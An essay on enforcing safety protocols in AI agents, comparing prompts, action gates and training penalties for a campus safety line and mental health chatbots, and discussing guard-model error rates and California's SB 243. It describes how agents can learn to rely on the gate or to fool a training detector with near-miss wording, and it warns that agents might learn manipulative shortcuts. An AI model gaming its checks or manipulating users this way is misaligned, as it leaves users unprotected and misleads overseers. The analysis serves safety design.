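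The gate handles the fight best because it sends the question whenever the agent omits it, whatever the reason. A prompt has no such backup. The untrained psychiatric interviewer also had detailed instructions but still missed a critical question in 96.9% of test intakes. A prompted campus agent would presumably do far better, since asking one fixed question is much easier than conducting an intake, but the university would have to measure how much better.

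The designer could spare the student at home a pointless question by letting the gate accept a reporter's statement that they are safe, but something then has to interpret that statement. "I'm home now" is reassuring from someone who was followed in the street, but not from someone reporting a flatmate. The prompt can handle this exception with a few more words ("unless the reporter has made it clear that they are safe"), and a capable model will usually apply them sensibly.

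For the reporter in the bathroom, the university would want the agent to alert officers at once, ask only questions the reporter can answer with a letter or two, and stay in the conversation. None of the three forms requires this. The gate does no harm while the agent keeps the conversation open. But if the reporter goes quiet and the agent tries to close the conversation after ten minutes, the software sends "Are you safe right now?" to a phone that may light up in front of the attacker. Requiring the same check before the agent passes the report to officers would also delay help, so the gate should apply only to closing the conversation.

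Under the penalty, asking this reporter the question lowers the expected reward by 3.5 points, while omitting it lowers the reward by 2, so the agent learns to omit it. Omitting it may be the right choice, but the agent does so to protect the report, and it will still say goodbye once the report is complete.

### Why filtering messages is not enough

Many chatbots already have an output filter, but Schmidgall and colleagues argue that even a strict one can't catch omissions, because it has nothing to block when the agent never asks a question.

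Software could block the message "Thank you, officers have your report" if the safety question is missing, but it would need the whole conversation and a list of requirements, which would make it an action gate. The argument is therefore against judging messages by their content alone.

Schmidgall and colleagues recommend three safeguards based on the whole conversation. A checklist tracks the topics covered and prevents the agent from ending the interview until it has dealt with the mandatory ones. A monitor checks the interview live for warning signs that the agent hasn't explored. A clinician verifies the result when the agent hands the patient over. Schmidgall and colleagues treat external safeguards as a precondition for using such a system, because even the trained agent failed to escalate 33 of 256 adversarial cases. They did not test these three safeguards, so we don't know how many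 of those failures each would have prevented.

The case of the manic software developer shows what each safeguard might add. Any sensible checklist includes a question about current medicines, which would probably reveal his steroid use, but it is less likely to include one about day trading. A monitor might connect the grandiose emails with reckless spending and suggest a question about money. To do that, it has to detect that something is missing, which the trained agent often failed to do.

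A clinician can also correct a bad response to a user's answer, which a checklist of questions can't do. However, the clinician gets involved only after the conversation. That delay is acceptable for an interview before an appointment, but not when the user has an attacker outside the door.

### The gate also needs a detector

The simplest gate sends the fixed question before every closing, whatever has already happened. This guarantees that the question is sent in every conversation the agent closes, but not in those the reporter abandons. Any refinement needs a detector. To avoid asking twice, the gate must detect when the agent has already asked the question in its own words, such as "Is he still near you?" For a requirement of the form "ask if X", it must determine whether X is true.

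Recent guard models suggest how reliable such a detector might be. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained models to read a written policy of 1 to 100 rules and a record of an agent's behaviour, then list the rules the agent broke. They tested the models on 1,000 records, half of which contained a violation. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, judged 89.5% of the records correctly. It missed 17.8% of the violations, and its published precision implies that it wrongly flagged 3.2% of the compliant records. GPT-5.2 missed only 6.2% of the violations but wrongly flagged about 42% of the compliant records.

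Suppose the campus agent asks the safety question unprompted in 900 of 1,000 conversations, and the gate's detector has one of these pairs of error rates.

| Detector | Omissions the gate lets through | Reporters who get the question twice |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 18 | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 374 |

Most organisations running a safety line would probably accept some repetition to catch the extra 12 omissions, but perhaps not 374 repeated questions. Finding one question in a short chat should be easier than checking a long record against dozens of rules, so a real gate could get better results than either row shows.

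The same errors matter less in training, where random errors only raise the penalty needed (from 0.9 to about 1.14 with AdaGuard's error rates). At a gate, each miss is a real conversation that ends without the question, so a detector good enough for training may not be good enough for a gate.

### The question and the answer

The best argument for training is that even a perfect gate guarantees only that the agent asks the question. In the psychiatric study, the people playing patients revealed the critical facts only when they judged, turn by turn, that the agent had built enough rapport and asked specific enough questions. A gate that acts when the agent tries to end the conversation asks its question at a poor time, because the agent has already stopped showing interest. Training can improve the whole conversation leading up to the question.

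There is some evidence that training improved how the agent related to patients. The psychiatrists playing patients reported that the trained agent built rapport in 76.4% of encounters and encouraged them to participate in 86.8%, compared with 56.4% and 54.7% for the untrained model. The psychiatrists who graded the transcripts rated the trained agent significantly higher on 17 of 18 clinical skills, but not on fostering the relationship.

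The experiment also relied on the assumption that patients open up after rapport, which was written into the instructions for the people and the simulator. It shows that an agent can learn to earn disclosure under those instructions, but not how often real patients behave that way. Schmidgall and colleagues themselves warn that an agent trained to overcome people's guardedness might discover manipulative shortcuts.

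A gate can act earlier. For example, the campus software could block questions about stolen property until the agent has asked about safety. But every reporter would then get the safety question at the same point in the conversation, and someone who gets it too soon may dismiss it.

The fixed wording also causes problems when the reporter is not the victim. If a parent in another city reports that somebody is following their daughter, the gate sends a question about whether the parent is safe. A prompted or trained agent might ask about the daughter instead, although nothing guarantees it. Because its wording is fixed, the gate is predictable in cases nobody foresaw but can't adapt to them.

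### A gate left on during training

A gate and a trained policy have different weaknesses, so it is natural to combine them. Overriding a learning agent's unsafe actions is an idea that predates today's language-model agents. Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, tried it in several games, including Crossroad, where the player crosses a road with seven moving cars. When the agent chose a move that would cause a collision, their rules replaced it with a random safe move. If no safe move existed, any move was allowed. One version applied the rules only while the agent was exploring by trying moves at random, and another applied them throughout training.

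Nikonova and colleagues compared agents that followed rules with an agent that had no rules but received a negative reward for each collision. The penalized agent did no better than the agents with rules, or even than an agent whose reward ignored collisions. They point out that an agent has to do something unsafe before it can learn from a penalty.

The result may not carry over to the campus line. An agent wins Crossroad by avoiding cars, so the rules helped it reach its goal, whereas asking the safety question only lowers the campus agent's original reward. The agents in the games also learned from the safe moves that the rules substituted for their own, but a dialogue agent that trains only on its own words learns nothing from a question that the software sent.

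Nikonova and colleagues warn that applying rules only during exploration doesn't guarantee safe behaviour afterwards. With GRPO, leaving a gate on throughout training can also be a problem. For example, a group of four campus conversations might all produce a complete report. In two of them, the agent asks the safety question itself and closes after six turns, for a reward of 7.0. In the other two, it tries to close after five turns, the software sends the question as a sixth, and the reward is again 7.0. The detector finds the question in all four transcripts, so the penalty never applies. Because all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't train the agent to ask the question itself.

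The problem gets worse if the software's message doesn't count as one of the agent's turns. Conversations that relied on the gate then earn a reward of 7.5, and the agent learns in training to leave the question to the gate.

The designer can fix this by turning the gate off in training, which is harmless when the reporters are simulated, or by keeping it on and counting every blocked attempt to close as an omission. With λ = 2, the second fix gives the agent a reward of 5.0 for relying on the gate and 7.0 for asking, so the agent again has a reason to ask.

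The agent's habits matter even if the gate will always be there, because the gate's detector can miss omissions. If the detector misses 17.8% of omissions and the agent never asks the question by itself, 17.8% of conversations end without the question. If the agent asks in 99% of conversations by itself, the figure falls to about 0.2%.

That calculation assumes that the detector is equally likely to miss any omission. If the designer used the same detector for the penalty, the agent may have learned wording that it wrongly accepts, such as "Stay safe!", and the gate would let most of the remaining omissions through. The gate should therefore use a different detector from the one used in training. The number of blocked attempts in the gate's log also shows roughly how often the trained agent still fails to follow the protocol.

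### Changing the protocol

Suppose the university decides the agent must also ask about injuries. With a prompt, someone adds a sentence and tests the result. With a gate, a programmer adds a condition and checks that the detector can recognise the new question. With a penalty, the designer has to choose another λ, make sure the question appears in the practice conversations, and retrain the agent. Much recent research on written policies aims to reduce that effort.

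In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, an early example from OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a written policy into small statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities went into the training reward. The researchers generated replies of known quality and fitted the weights so that better replies scored higher. A campus designer could choose λ in a similar way, by ranking sample conversations instead of guessing a number.

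The model trained with written rules scored 97.1 on a measure that combined safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety ratings and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. The method was also easier to update. In one experiment, some human raters had preferred replies to people at risk of self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. Correcting such a mistake often means collecting new ratings, whereas changing a written rule only requires editing it, checking the grader and training the model again.

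Mu and colleagues also observed that language models judge a narrow statement more accurately than a whole policy. Even on narrow statements, average accuracy was 94% with the largest grader and 44% with the smallest. A gate's detector should therefore check whether the agent asked if the reporter is safe, rather than whether the agent followed the protocol. LogiDebrief's formal checks similarly combine many small questions.

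In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that takes the written rules as input along with the conversation. An organisation can therefore change the rules without retraining the reward model, though it still has to retrain the dialogue model. They used their reward model to train a small Mistral model for five settings, including a game studio and a language-learning service, and multiplied its safety score by a helpfulness score. Across two training methods, it gave a better combined result than two other safety models in all ten comparisons.

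The combined result can hide a loss of safety. For the language-learning service, one training method scored 0.83 for safety and 4.71 for helpfulness. With an ordinary Llama model as the judge of safety, the scores were 0.93 and 3.04. An organisation that cares most about its safety question might prefer the second pair.

The reward model also adjusted only partly to changes in the rules. It flagged 84.3% of replies that broke one particular rule. Deleting the rule from the text lowered this rate by only 12.5 points, while replacing it with an explicit permission lowered it by 70.8 points. An organisation that drops a requirement should therefore write that the agent no longer has to ask, rather than just remove the sentence. The model judges the last reply in a conversation, so a designer who wanted to use it to detect omissions would have to apply it to the closing message, which Jiang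 and colleagues don't test.

Guards like AdaGuard don't need retraining because they read the current policy while the agent is running. On policies of 51 to 100 rules, the largest version still judged 88.4% of records correctly, but it named exactly the right set of broken rules in only 77.2%. Judging the record correctly matters more if the guard only has to block a closing, while naming the right rules matters more if it also has to choose which missing question to send.

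### When protocols conflict

Suppose the university also requires the agent to send nothing more once a reporter asks it to stop messaging. The reporter in the bathroom writes "stop texting" before the agent has asked about safety. If a gate enforces each rule, the agent can't close the conversation until it has asked about safety, but it isn't allowed to ask, so the conversation stays open until it times out. If the rules are two sentences in the prompt instead, the model has to pick one to follow, and its choice may vary between conversations.

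When the agent can't avoid both penalties, it learns to accept the smaller one. If the penalty is 2 for omitting the question and 5 for messaging after "stop texting", the agent closes the conversation without sending a message. This is consistent, but it makes sense only if somebody chose the two numbers with this case in mind. With gates, someone has to write down which rule takes priority, which is extra work but means the organisation makes the decision openly.

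A large manual also raises the simpler problem of finding the right protocol. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard that reads a short description of each available policy, fetches the full text of up to five that look relevant, and then judges the agent's behaviour. It fetched the right policy about 99.4% of the time when there were 10 to choose from and about 97.1% when there were 50. Its judgments still improved slightly, from 86.1 to 87.9 on a score that combines missed violations and false alarms. So a guard can work well with a library of 50 protocols. But the training reward was based on only one correct policy per case, and fetching that one along with several others still counted as a success. The results therefore don't show what the guard would do when two policies apply and conflict.

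### What mental health chatbots use

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of 21 mental health chatbots. Nine studies reported using prompts to control the model. One of these chatbots, HopeBot, used a prompt that made it follow the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, with a set question order and scoring rules. When testers sent it simulated suicidal messages, it replied with general reassurance and did not direct them to emergency care.

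Other chatbots combine a language model with fixed rules. One personal assistant sends most messages to ChatGPT, but when it detects a high-risk topic, it bypasses the model and sends a prepared reply with crisis line numbers. Woebot checks each user message before the model responds, bases its answers on a library of approved material, and checks the model's reply before sending it. In a trial of Therabot, clinicians supervised every reply and stepped in 13 times, for example to correct inappropriate medical advice.

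Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that chatbots relying mainly on prompts had the most visible failures, and that those combining several safeguards had the most credible safety records. This fits the argument for gates, but the evidence is fairly weak. Only two of the studies had a formal process for recording harm, so many failures probably went unnoticed. Some of the chatbots with several safeguards also had human monitoring, so it is hard to tell how much the software contributed. Reviewing every message by hand is unlikely to work at scale, so Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest using classifiers to pick out conversations for human review.

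Most of these safeguards react to something already written, so they do nothing for a person who has suicidal thoughts and doesn't mention them.

### Showing compliance with a law

An auditor has different evidence for each of the three forms. Anyone can read an instruction in a prompt, but the auditor needs transcripts to check whether the agent followed it. A penalty leaves no readable rule in the finished agent, so the auditor has to use test conversations. A gate can log every attempt to close, every block and every question it sends.

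The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. The law excludes bots used only for customer service or a business's operational purposes, so it probably wouldn't cover the campus line.

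Under section 22602(b) of the 2025 text, an operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

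The 2025 text does not require the chatbot to ask users about suicide, and the duty to refer begins only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that never asks will probably hear about fewer such thoughts and so have fewer referrals to make, which is the same difficulty as with the Nashville snake bite.

The law doesn't prescribe a form for the referral duty, so an operator could write it into a prompt, a software rule or a training reward. But the reporting requirement favours software. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many of these referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year. Software that sends a fixed notification can count them exactly. If a prompted or trained model makes referrals in its own words, the operator needs a detector to find them, and the count includes the detector's mistakes. People could also dispute whether a hotline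 number in the middle of a long reply counts as a "notification".

Even an exact count of referrals would not show how many suicidal users the chatbot missed. A report of 1,000 referrals could come from a chatbot that responded to every suicidal user or from one that missed half of them. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it limits the annual report to the number of referrals and descriptions of the operator's protocols, so the report would not include the detector's miss rate. To estimate that rate, the operator would need people to label a sample of conversations, including ones in which the software sent no referral. The estimate could matter in court, because anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

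California has since added to the law with a second act, signed on 10 September 2026, which amends section 22602 and adds a new chapter on children's safety (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). According to Lecher (*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026), the act introduces time limits for minors, built-in mental health resources and safety plans, and will require operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

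An operator that only trained its chatbot to raise these alerts could present test results but could not prove that a particular alert went out. Software that sends the alert can log the time and the recipient. The log would contain no entry for a threat that the detector missed, so the operator would still need to check a sample of conversations without alerts.
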